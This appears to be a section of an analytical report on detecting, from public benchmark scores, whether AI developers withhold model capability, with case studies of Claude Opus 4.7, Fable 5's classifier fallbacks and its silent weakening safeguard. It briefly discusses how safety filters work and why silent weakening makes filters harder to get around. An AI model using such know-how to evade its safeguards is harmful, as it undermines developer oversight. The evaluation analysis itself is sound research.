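Marie (2026), in *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, reports that several recent "instruct" models, which developers market as giving direct answers, write out lengthy reasoning first. One is Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, part of the open-weight Qwen3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first Qwen3 models did moderately well on the AIME mathematics competition with reasoning switched off, and this later model scored nearly 30 points higher. On such problems it writes thousands of tokens, questioning itself and making partial attempts, before it answers. Marie then tested several instruct models on AIME questions with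 different token limits and a prompt meant to isolate direct answering. Many of them relied on a good deal of unlabelled reasoning, and the amount varied widely.

A model's working can be even harder to see when it has tools. Claude Opus 4.5's FrontierMath score fell very little when a tester switched off its reasoning, because the model used its Python tool as a notepad. It wrote long comments in the code, printed something trivial, and then did the same again.

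Outsiders can check for this by counting the tokens in each answer, including anything the model sends to a tool. They can also tell the model to give only the final answer and discard any response that contains more. If Tarn 3's score fell from 85% to 50% under that rule, much of the 85% came from reasoning. The small further gain in reasoning mode would then be expected.

### Other innocent routes to a high score

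A developer can train a non-reasoning model on solutions that a reasoning model wrote. The trained model may copy the long reasoning, which a token count would reveal, or it may learn quicker methods and keep its answers short. Tarn could still be withholding capability in this case, because the strong reasoning model that wrote the solutions could be one it has never released. But that model could also be the reasoning mode Tarn already sells, or another company's open-weight model, and outsiders can't tell which from the trained model's score.

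Many developers train one set of weights to answer both with and without reasoning, which Anthropic called hybrid reasoning when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Training the model to reason changes the same weights that produce its direct answers, so those answers may improve too, which would narrow the gap between the modes by raising the lower score. An outsider can check for this by running both modes of Tarn 2 and Tarn 3 on the same fresh questions. If both modes improved and the non-reasoning mode improved more, shared training is a good explanation. If the developer had capped reasoning, the reasoning score would be more likely to stay flat while the non-reasoning score rose, although a test that is too easy could produce the same result.

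More pretraining, better training data or a larger size can also improve a model's direct answers by letting it do more of the reasoning internally. In that case, its score should stay high both when it is forced to give short answers and when the questions are newly written.

Contamination can greatly raise a non-reasoning score, since a model can repeat a memorized answer without reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% on past AIME problems and two other well-known mathematics collections without writing any reasoning. Its success rate on these problems was unrelated to their difficulty, which is strong evidence of memorization. On a set of more obscure problems, where it failed more often on harder questions, it scored 45%. An outsider who took the higher scores at face value could have wrongly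 inferred that Anthropic was hiding an exceptionally strong reasoning model.

New questions are the best check for contamination. Comparing a model's success rate with question difficulty is also useful, because anyone can do it with old questions if someone has rated how hard they are.

### What models can do with no written reasoning

Greenblatt's more obscure set had 907 problems, mostly easy ones from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. In the prompt, Greenblatt gave the model ten solved examples and told it to reply with only a number. With Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", so that the model had to write the answer next. In some runs the prompt stated the problem five times.

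| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated five times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 39.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7% | 10.1% |

With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6%. Reasoning therefore produced a large gain here, as assumed in the argument against Tarn. But part of that gain arises because the comparison run allowed no written working, while an ordinary non-reasoning mode allows some.

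Repeating the problem helped, and so did meaningless filler. Opus 4.5 rose to 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, apparently because the extra text gave the model room for more internal calculation. The most effective method differed between models. On a second set of problems, all randomly generated arithmetic, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% with a plain prompt, 68.3% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times, and 31.8% with filler, so a tester who used only filler would have badly underestimated it.

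The arithmetic results also vary widely between companies. GPT-5.2 scored 25.0% with the plain prompt, less than half of Gemini 3 Pro's score, though OpenAI and Google were both selling strong reasoning models. So a model that beats a rival by a wide margin without reasoning may not have a similar advantage when both use reasoning.

Scores like these are easier to compare over time when expressed as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time. Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), where "CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning steps, used Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would take a typical AIME entrant. With the problem stated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems it had rated at three to four minutes. Greenblatt considered the estimates roughly reasonable,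 but they are one model's guesses about how long people would take.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) extended the method to 43 benchmarks and 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5. The benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and several skills relevant to safety. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning. The researchers had timed people working with a calculator, pencil and paper on some questions, and they used Claude Opus 4.7's estimates of human time for the rest. As a second measure of difficulty, they counted the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used in any successful attempt out of eight at each question.

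GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens on the second measure. Since 2019 the time horizon had doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). It still grew when the researchers left out any one model or looked at one subject at a time. Direct answers have been improving for years across the industry, so a non-reasoning score that looks extraordinary beside models from a year or two earlier may be in line with the trend.

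Ward and colleagues also offer some support for the claim that reasoning adds a lot. Earlier researchers had found a doubling time of 182 days, about half as long, on software tasks where models could reason in writing. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. But the two trends come from different tasks, so the gap between them can't be used to predict how much any particular model should gain from reasoning.

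### GPT-6 Astra and the trend

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose far above the trend. If time horizons had kept doubling every 373 days, a new leading model would have had a time horizon of about four minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Without writing any reasoning, Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, and it scored an average of 19.5 points higher across all 37. It scored 89% on GPQA Diamond, against 64% for GPT-5.5, and 77% on competition mathematics, against 39%.

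It is clearer that Astra improved than by how many minutes. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the tests had too few hard tasks to find the task length at which it fails half the time. The standard calculation on the short-answer tests gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. That cut the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had mastered cut it to about 9 minutes. One reader objected that the made-up failures were determining the result, and the researchers agreed that this was a big limitation.

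Such a jump could mean that the model had already seen the questions. Rohan Subramani first guessed this about Astra, then wrote 24 new prompts to check. Most of them required chaining several facts. One asked for the surname of the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain in sake. Astra answered it correctly in all 20 attempts, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each, and the API reported zero reasoning tokens throughout. After these tests, Subramani no longer strongly suspected contamination. The prompts weren't a systematic sample, but for ruling out memorized answers, having new questions matters more than having many.

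Subramani leans towards architecture as the explanation. The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that Astra was a looped transformer. For each token it writes, a looped transformer passes its intermediate results through the same layers more than once, instead of just once like an ordinary model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that uses its 22 layers twice and so calculates as deeply as a 44-layer model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra works this way. Its chief scientist has said only that the depth of calculation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would also be true of an ordinary model with more layers.

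Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses looping, but that better training methods and data probably account for most of its success. Looping passes through the model's layers more times, which may let the model write fewer reasoning tokens, but Raschka points out that a larger model can have the same effect.

None of these explanations involves a cap. Without reasoning, Astra did several times better on the time-horizon scale than the trend predicted, and OpenAI was selling the same model with reasoning. Anyone who took the high scores without reasoning as a sign of a hidden reasoning model would have overlooked at least three ordinary causes that outsiders were still trying to tell apart.

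### How much reasoning should add

Tarn 3 gained 7 points from reasoning and its rivals gained 15, which looks like a clear difference. On the logit scale it disappears:

- **Tarn 3, from 85% to 92%:** ln(0.92 / 0.08) − ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 2.44 − 1.73 = 0.71
- **Rivals, from 60% to 75%:** ln(0.75 / 0.25) − ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69

Reasoning roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer in both cases. Tarn 3 had only 15 points left to gain, and it gained nearly half of them. This is a ceiling effect, in which a test can't show much improvement because scores are already close to the maximum.

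Even an enormous gain would look modest in percentage points from such a high score. Opus 4.5's rise from 45.2% to 90.6% on Greenblatt's problems was a gain of 45.4 points, or 2.46 on the logit scale. The same logit gain would take Tarn 3 from 85% to 98.5%, less than 14 points. Without reasoning, Astra scores 89% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5.5 scores 64%, so reasoning can add at most 11 points to Astra's score and 36 to GPT-5.5's. An outsider who ranked the two models by how many points they gained from reasoning could easily conclude that OpenAI had capped Astra, when it had only improved Astra's score without reasoning.

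Faulty questions lower the highest possible score further. Suppose 5% of the answer key is wrong and a model that knows the subject always loses those points, so the maximum is 95%. As shares of that maximum, Tarn 3's scores become 89.5% and 96.8%, and the gain from reasoning rises from 0.71 to 1.28 in log-odds.

Chance also matters more near the ceiling. On a test of 198 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two modes' answers, the 95% confidence interval for a 7-point gain runs from about 2.5 to 11.5 points. If the lower score stays at 85%, that interval corresponds to a gain of 0.2 to 1.6 on the logit scale. Reasoning might therefore barely help Tarn 3, or help it far more than it helps the rivals.

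The ceiling effect doesn't rule out that Tarn is withholding capability, because a test that is too easy to show a large gain from reasoning can't reveal whether that gain is missing. A harder test could reveal this, ideally one on which Tarn 3 scores well below 50% without reasoning. Rival models have to be compared on the same test, because benchmarks have different slopes. Using Epoch AI's published values, a gain of 0.71 corresponds to about 3 points on its capability index for ARC-AGI and about 9 for WeirdML.

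Some kinds of task also gain little from reasoning in any model. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on newly collected questions, running each question four times. The text problems included college coursework and word puzzles, and the reasoning models consistently did better on the challenging ones, using a few thousand more tokens. On questions about images, written reasoning brought no notable gain. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's models became worse at following precise instructions. The sets were small, with 41 coursework questions and 31 puzzles of one type, and the models date from 2025. Still, the 15 points that models gain from reasoning in mathematics would be the wrong baseline for Tarn 3 on a vision test.

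### When a better reasoning version doesn't appear

A developer with an excellent non-reasoning model doesn't necessarily have an excellent reasoning model too. Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems that a program can check and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This takes computing power, suitable problems and time, and if Tarn hasn't done that work, it has no reasoning model to withhold.

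Cost is another ordinary reason for a company to sell only brief reasoning. Marie notes that reasoning models often write 10 to 20 times as many tokens as instruct models. This choice can be withholding if the company has a longer mode working, but outsiders can't tell from the non-reasoning score whether it does.

An outsider with a paid account can run two tests that address the question more directly. The first is to ask the non-reasoning mode to work through each problem step by step, with a generous token limit. If it then beats the official reasoning mode on a hard test, Tarn is selling less reasoning ability than its model can display. The second is to run the reasoning mode at every level Tarn sells. If the score is still rising steeply at the highest level, longer reasoning would probably raise it further.

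Either result would justify a closer look at Tarn but wouldn't show why the limit was there. Poor reasoning training could explain the first result, and price could explain the second. Outsiders learned that GPT-5.6 Sol had a reasoning level OpenAI didn't sell from OpenAI's own statement, not from how well the model did without reasoning.

### The Claude models that left OpenAI's line

Shortly before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a contributor to the forum LessWrong asked whether Anthropic was going for ability without intelligence. The evidence was a chart showing each model's time horizon and its result on Starburst, a test of novel problem-solving that the contributor had designed. METR, an organization that tests AI models, had published the time horizons, which are for tasks where the model may reason in writing. The contributor had converted the Starburst results to a scale from 1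 to 5 by intuition, long before making the chart.

On a plot of Starburst results and the length of tasks a model could handle, OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to o3 and o4-mini-high, fell roughly on a straight line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning mode, fell on the same line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude with a reasoning mode, and the Claude 4 models fell on a separate line with a similar slope. They could handle longer tasks than OpenAI models with the same Starburst result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did worse on Starburst than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though reasoning ought to help with that kind of problem.

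The contributor offered three explanations and found none convincing. Anthropic might be bad at training models to reason, which seemed unlikely. It might be concentrating on coding to win the race to advanced AI, which seemed more plausible but didn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become worse at Starburst. Or it might be trying to build safer AI by getting as much narrow ability as possible out of as little general intelligence as possible. The contributor was sceptical of this, called the whole post speculative, and wanted more reliable Starburst results, especially for older Claude models. The drop from 3.5 to 3.7 might have been noise.

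These caveats greatly weaken the evidence. The second line rested on a handful of models, and the case for a break at the start of reasoning depended heavily on one comparison, between 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. The contributor also pointed out that METR's longer tasks tended to require coding and machine-learning knowledge as well as persistence. A company that worked hard on coding would therefore get longer time horizons at the same level of general problem-solving, and its models would fall on a separate line even if no one had limited their intelligence.

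The coding explanation fits what Anthropic said in its technical report on Claude Opus 4.5, where it named software engineering and the use of tools and computers as the model's most prominent strengths. Epoch AI describes a similar profile, which it calls "Claudiness". A deliberate limit on general intelligence would produce much the same chart, so the chart does little to distinguish the two explanations, and the coding explanation was more probable to begin with.

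Later models are a better test, because a lasting limit should have kept Claude behind in general ability. The contributor had called Anthropic's progress on METR's tasks unexpectedly slow. In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had published, though the 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 20. That result is weak evidence of general intelligence, since METR's tasks favoured Claude's strengths. Greenblatt's problems are more relevant, because they involve no coding or tools. On the arithmetic set, Opus 4.5 scored 46.8% with no written reasoning, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5.2. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models on Epoch AI's general index.

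Those results are hard to reconcile with a continuing policy of keeping Claude's general intelligence low. Anthropic could have limited its early 2025 models and then changed its mind, but the only sign of that was a few points on a chart, and the chart's author doubted them.

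## Testing the method on restrictions that developers have admitted

Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld capability in 2026 and admitted it. Outsiders therefore know at least part of the truth about these cases, and can test whether they would have detected the restrictions from the public scores alone.

### Claude Opus 4.7's cybersecurity skills

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nine days after publishing test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic said in the launch post that it had experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cybersecurity abilities during training, but it didn't explain how, or say how much those abilities fell, if at all.

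CyberGym is the obvious place to look for an effect. Each of its 1,507 tasks describes a known weakness in a real open-source program, which the model has to reproduce. *Two Red Bars* (2026), a blog post for security teams, gives CyberGym scores from Anthropic's launch chart of 73.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 (the previous model), 73.1% for Opus 4.7 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic repeated the figures for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in the system card (the long report on tests and safety that a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.8, the next model in the series.

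A fall of 0.7 points means little by itself. With 1,507 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a 4-point fall to a 2.5-point rise. The cybersecurity score might look suspicious because it barely changed while other skills improved. The table adds launch figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* and Kami Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks*, and its last column gives each change on the logit scale.

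| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro | Reasoning about documents | 57.1% | 80.6% | +1.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 80.8% | 87.6% | +0.52 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software, harder tasks | 53.4% | 64.3% | +0.45 |
| Terminal coding | Command-line work | 65.4% | 69.4% | +0.18 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing security weaknesses | 73.8% | 73.1% | −0.04 |
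| BrowseComp | Searching the web | 83.7% | 79.3% | −0.29 |

The average gain on the benchmarks other than CyberGym is 0.40. The same gain on CyberGym would have given Opus 4.7 a score of about 81%, so its residual is about −8 points, which could easily look like a cap.

But the gains on the other five benchmarks vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.52. After allowing for that variation and for the uncertainty of an average based on five numbers, CyberGym's gain is only about three-quarters of a standard deviation below the average. Roughly one ordinary benchmark in four would do as badly. The calculation is crude because the five benchmarks aren't a random sample and the two SWE-bench tests overlap. Still, a flat score would stand out only if the other gains were far more uniform.

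Specialisation explains the pattern about as well as a cap does. Anthropic promoted Opus 4.7 mainly as an advance in software engineering, and a company that concentrates on coding and documents should expect smaller gains elsewhere. Suppose three-quarters of models with a real reduction would score this low on CyberGym, and a quarter of models without a reduction would too. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises a 2% prior probability of a reduction to about 6%. Anthropic's public worry about hacking justifies a higher prior, but even a 10% prior would rise only to 25%.

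CyberGym was also a poor test. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached its ceiling. Some descriptions are too vague to identify the right weakness, and leading models can crash the program in more than 95% of tasks if any crash counts. A model that had become much better at hacking might therefore have gained only a few points.

The reported score for the older model, Opus 4.6, also changed. A summary of the Mythos Preview system card by the GitHub user hugobowne lists it at 67%, and Anthropic's chart nine days later showed 73.8%. That difference is about ten times as large as the drop that attracted attention. Someone who compared Opus 4.7 with the older figure would have seen a 6-point gain instead of a small fall.

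Other cybersecurity tests give no more support for a cap. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reports that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 96% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that Anthropic later dropped because it had become too easy. Another test asks a model to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.7 fully succeeded in 1.2% of attempts, against 0.8% for Opus 4.6, and partly succeeded in 45.2%, against 22.8%. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 at least partly succeeded in 35.2% of attempts. The two figures conflict, but by either one Opus 4.7 did much better than Opus 4.6 at a skill that Anthropic had tried to reduce.

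Opus 4.8 makes another check possible. If the reduction had pushed Opus 4.7 far below its natural level, and Anthropic didn't repeat it, then Opus 4.8 should have gained more in cybersecurity than in general ability. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index puts Opus 4.8 a third of the way from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview. The cybersecurity tests, run without safety filters, put it here:

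| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Share of the gap Opus 4.8 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 | 33% |
| Firefox, at least partial success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% | 65% |
| CyberGym | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% | 57% |
| ExploitBench, out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 | 29% |
| Firefox, full success | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% | 11% |

Opus 4.8 covered more than a third of the gap on two measures and less than a third on the other two. Equal score gains on these tests may not be equally hard to achieve, and Anthropic may have held Opus 4.8 back too. But an outsider wouldn't find a consistent rebound across the four measures.

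Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 with filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests, and their effect is large enough to notice without a baseline. With the filters on, Opus 4.7 scored 7.1% on CyberGym instead of 73.1%, Opus 4.8 scored 1.0% instead of 78.8%, and both scored zero on the Firefox test.

Some readers drew firm conclusions from the launch chart anyway. *Two Red Bars* describes the CyberGym result as "a business decision, not a training accident". Kami Labs called the throttling "almost certainly intentional" and extended the claim to web search and command-line work. Both were right that Anthropic had tried to limit cybersecurity, but Anthropic had already said so in the launch post, and the 0.7-point fall on CyberGym added almost no evidence. Anthropic did not admit to limiting web search. If it hadn't, then the fall in the web search score, which was six times as large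 as CyberGym's, had some cause other than a deliberate restriction.

Even a test designed for professional use could mislead at first. The security company XBOW (2026) runs every new model against open-source applications in which it once found a real vulnerability. Opus 4.7 "looked weak" because it found noticeably fewer vulnerabilities than older models within a fixed number of replies. Such a limit penalises any model that does less in each reply, as XBOW's heading "Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals" suggests Opus 4.7 did.

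### Claude Fable 5's visible restrictions

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, comes much closer to a clean experiment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, adds classifiers, which are separate programs that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. Flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead or, by default in the API, are refused. Any difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same test should therefore come from the safeguards.

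Outsiders had no access to Mythos 5, so they could only choose how to count the flagged requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the two GPQA Diamond scores mentioned earlier came from Vals AI, which got 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals marked wrong.

Assuming both scores come from the same run, we can estimate from them how much of the test the filter blocked. The filter must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions, because Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the 37.6-point difference. It can't have flagged more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly itself. If it flagged 40%, Fable 5 got about 93% of the remaining questions right, almost the same as the combined score.

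The scores alone would certainly have revealed the restriction if refusals were marked wrong, because the gap is about ten standard errors wide. The API also labels each refusal. With the fallback on, the scores would not have revealed it. Opus 4.8 is good enough at graduate science to answer in the newer model's place, and Fable 5 came second on the leaderboard. A reader who saw only that result would have no reason to suspect that another model had written two-fifths of the answers.

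Averaging over many subjects hides the restriction just as well. On the Vals Index, which combines several tests of economically useful work, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. The filter lowered this general score by only 0.2 points, compared with 38 points on a science test.

Other testers triggered the filter at very different rates. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, found that about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still came first with those answers included. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks carried out with tools, about 35% of tasks were refused. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic estimated in its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of ordinary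 sessions involved no fallback. Benchmarks contain far more science and security questions than ordinary use does, so they overstate how often customers trigger the filter.

Agents' Last Exam also shows how a fallback affects performance. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate on tasks diverted to a fallback model was 17.6%. Opus 4.8, tested separately, passed 15.8%. The diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the others, but the result is consistent with a model whose ability drops to an older model's level on certain topics. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to get these figures.

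That drop to an older model's level is the most useful sign for an outsider. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity because the fallback is so effective. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, Epoch AI lists Mythos 5 at 36.7% and Opus 4.8 at 16.6%. Fable 5 should therefore score around 17% with the fallback, about 20 points lower than it would without it. A model that leads in coding but scores a generation behind in hacking would have a large selective residual. An outsider who didn't know about the fallback could reasonably suspect a cap, though a lack of cybersecurity training could also explain the gap.

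People who know that a filter exists can also blame it for failures it didn't cause. Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks. The model passed the functional tests on 59.8% of them, which Endor Labs called middling. Endor Labs reports that no content-policy block occurred on any of the tasks, which suggests that the cybersecurity filter did not cause the failures.

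The filter also kept changing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how a reporter's question, "What is protein?", triggered the fallback on a Wednesday but got a normal answer soon afterwards. Two testers could therefore get different scores from the same model in the same week without being able to see why.

According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, three days after the launch, following an export-control directive from the US government, so outsiders had very little time to test them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, had already declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to expose its private questions. A score missing for this kind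 of reason has nothing to do with how capable the model is, even though the gap looks odd in a table.

### Claude Fable 5's silent restriction

Fable 5 also launched with the hidden restriction described earlier, which weakened its answers on AI research. Anthropic left it out of the launch post and disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page system card. It applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* preserves the original text.

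Anthropic named three methods of weakening the answers. It could modify the prompt before the model read it. It could also use steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It didn't publish an estimate of how much worse the affected answers would be.

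Anthropic's stated reason was that a model this capable could speed up rival developers whose safety measures might not be adequate for their models. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but that only restrains customers who intend to comply. The card didn't explain why the safeguard had to be silent. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that a visible refusal helps people trying to get past a filter, because it tells them at once whether an attempt has failed. But the post also points out that if silence works better, it's strange that Anthropic didn't use it for biology and hacking, where the danger seems greater.

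Critics objected to the secrecy more than to the limit. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov argues that a user can recover from a mistaken refusal but can't detect a mistaken weakening, because it looks like a hard problem or a bad prompt. On this view, the 0.03% figure isn't reassuring, because it counts every time the safeguard triggers and doesn't reveal how many of those cases were mistakes. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier there too.

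Understanding AI reports that critics also worried the restriction would keep academic researchers from benchmarking the model. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research would have to give it the kind of task that triggered the safeguard. The researcher would then unknowingly publish a weakened model's score, misleading anyone who used it to judge how fast AI might speed up its own development.

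Anthropic dropped the covert limits late on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic would now visibly route flagged requests about frontier model development to Opus 4.8, like those about hacking and biology. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and listed the change in its changelog.

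The public learned of this restriction because Anthropic described it in the card and people read it there. A general benchmark could not have revealed it. Suppose that 0.03% of a benchmark's questions triggered the safeguard, that Fable 5 would normally get 80% of questions right, and that it got every affected question wrong. Its average would fall by 0.03% × 80, or 0.024 percentage points. Without pairing the answers, the weakened and unweakened versions would each have to answer about 21 million questions for that difference to be statistically significant, and GPQA Diamond has only 198. Most benchmarks contain no questions about training large models, so their results would not change at all.

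A benchmark aimed at the restricted topic could show a much larger drop. Suppose it has 200 tasks on building systems to train large models, nearly all of them trigger the safeguard, and the success rate falls from 80% to 60%. That is about 4.5 standard errors below the unweakened model's score. Outsiders had no unweakened model to test, so they would have to estimate a baseline. If ordinary scores vary around that baseline with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, as in the earlier worked example, the same gap is only 2.6 standard deviations. A gap of that size is suggestive only if someone predicted it in advance, rather than finding it by searching through 20 scores.

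A tester could avoid needing a baseline by writing the tasks in matched pairs. In each pair, one task would ask for software to prepare data for a large language model, and the other for equally difficult software to prepare weather records. If Fable 5 solved 80% of the weather tasks and 70% of the matching AI tasks over 300 pairs, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two results in a pair, the difference would be about four standard errors. The tester would also have to run the pairs on another company's model, in case the AI tasks were harder. But this design depends on knowing which topic to test, and outsiders knew the topic only because Anthropic had named it.

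Individual users would probably have noticed nothing. After the change, one reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and wrote that the work was so good that they wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. Another reader argued that a determined rival company would soon learn to recognise weakened answers. A third doubted this, because a rival that had never seen the full-strength answers would have nothing to compare them with. Outsiders in general lack this baseline, and a large research budget wouldn't necessarily provide it.

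Willison (2026) believes this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Nobody can tell from the scores whether any company had used them earlier without announcing them.

Later models have kept the visible restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes one model in two configurations, with extra safeguards on the public version for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic did relax one limit by letting the public version look for vulnerabilities in source code. A cybersecurity score could therefore rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 partly because of this change in the safeguards.

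### Skills left out of training

Besides adding filters to a finished model, a developer can keep a skill out from the start by removing relevant text from the training data. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments by O'Brien and colleagues are the closest thing to a controlled trial of this approach. They include a model trained on the unfiltered text, which provides a baseline that outsiders nearly always lack. The gap between its score and a filtered model's score on questions about biological threats directly measures the effect of filtering the data.

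Someone who had only the filtered model's scores could also have found the gap. The model's general ability was almost intact, so a baseline built from other tests would have predicted a higher score on the biological threat questions than the model got. But they couldn't have told from this negative residual whether the gap in the training data was deliberate.

The size of the gap also depends on how well the model would have scored without filtering. On a test with four options, guessing scores 25%. If a small model would have scored 40% with the full data, removing all its knowledge of the subject lowers its score by about 15 points. A leading commercial model that would have scored 90% could lose 65 points. Data filtering is therefore easiest to detect in the strongest models, provided somebody runs the relevant test and the developer's safety filters don't block the questions.

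Commercial developers seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell whether they removed a particular subject from it. Anthropic states that it cleaned the training data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with methods that included removing duplicates and classifying documents. That description would be accurate whether the company had removed spam or virology.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a real case near this border. Anthropic describes it as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes its hacking skill to general improvement. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, judges the model comparable to Fable 5 on many practical tasks but weaker at offensive hacking, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. This counts as withholding if Anthropic would not have wanted the skill even with no extra effort needed to produce it. Anthropic's earlier attempt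 to reduce the same skill in Opus 4.7 suggests that it would not have.

### Models that stayed private

Mythos Preview was the largest withheld capability that outsiders knew about in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them. The public couldn't use the model but could read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, which reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had access, and found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

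All of this evidence came from Anthropic or from testers it had given access. Without it, the scores of Anthropic's public models look normal. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the trend line in Anthropic's own capability index, although Anthropic already had a model that scored 4.2 points higher. An outsider who fitted the same line to the public models would have found no shortfall, because a trend based on released models leaves out the models a company withholds.

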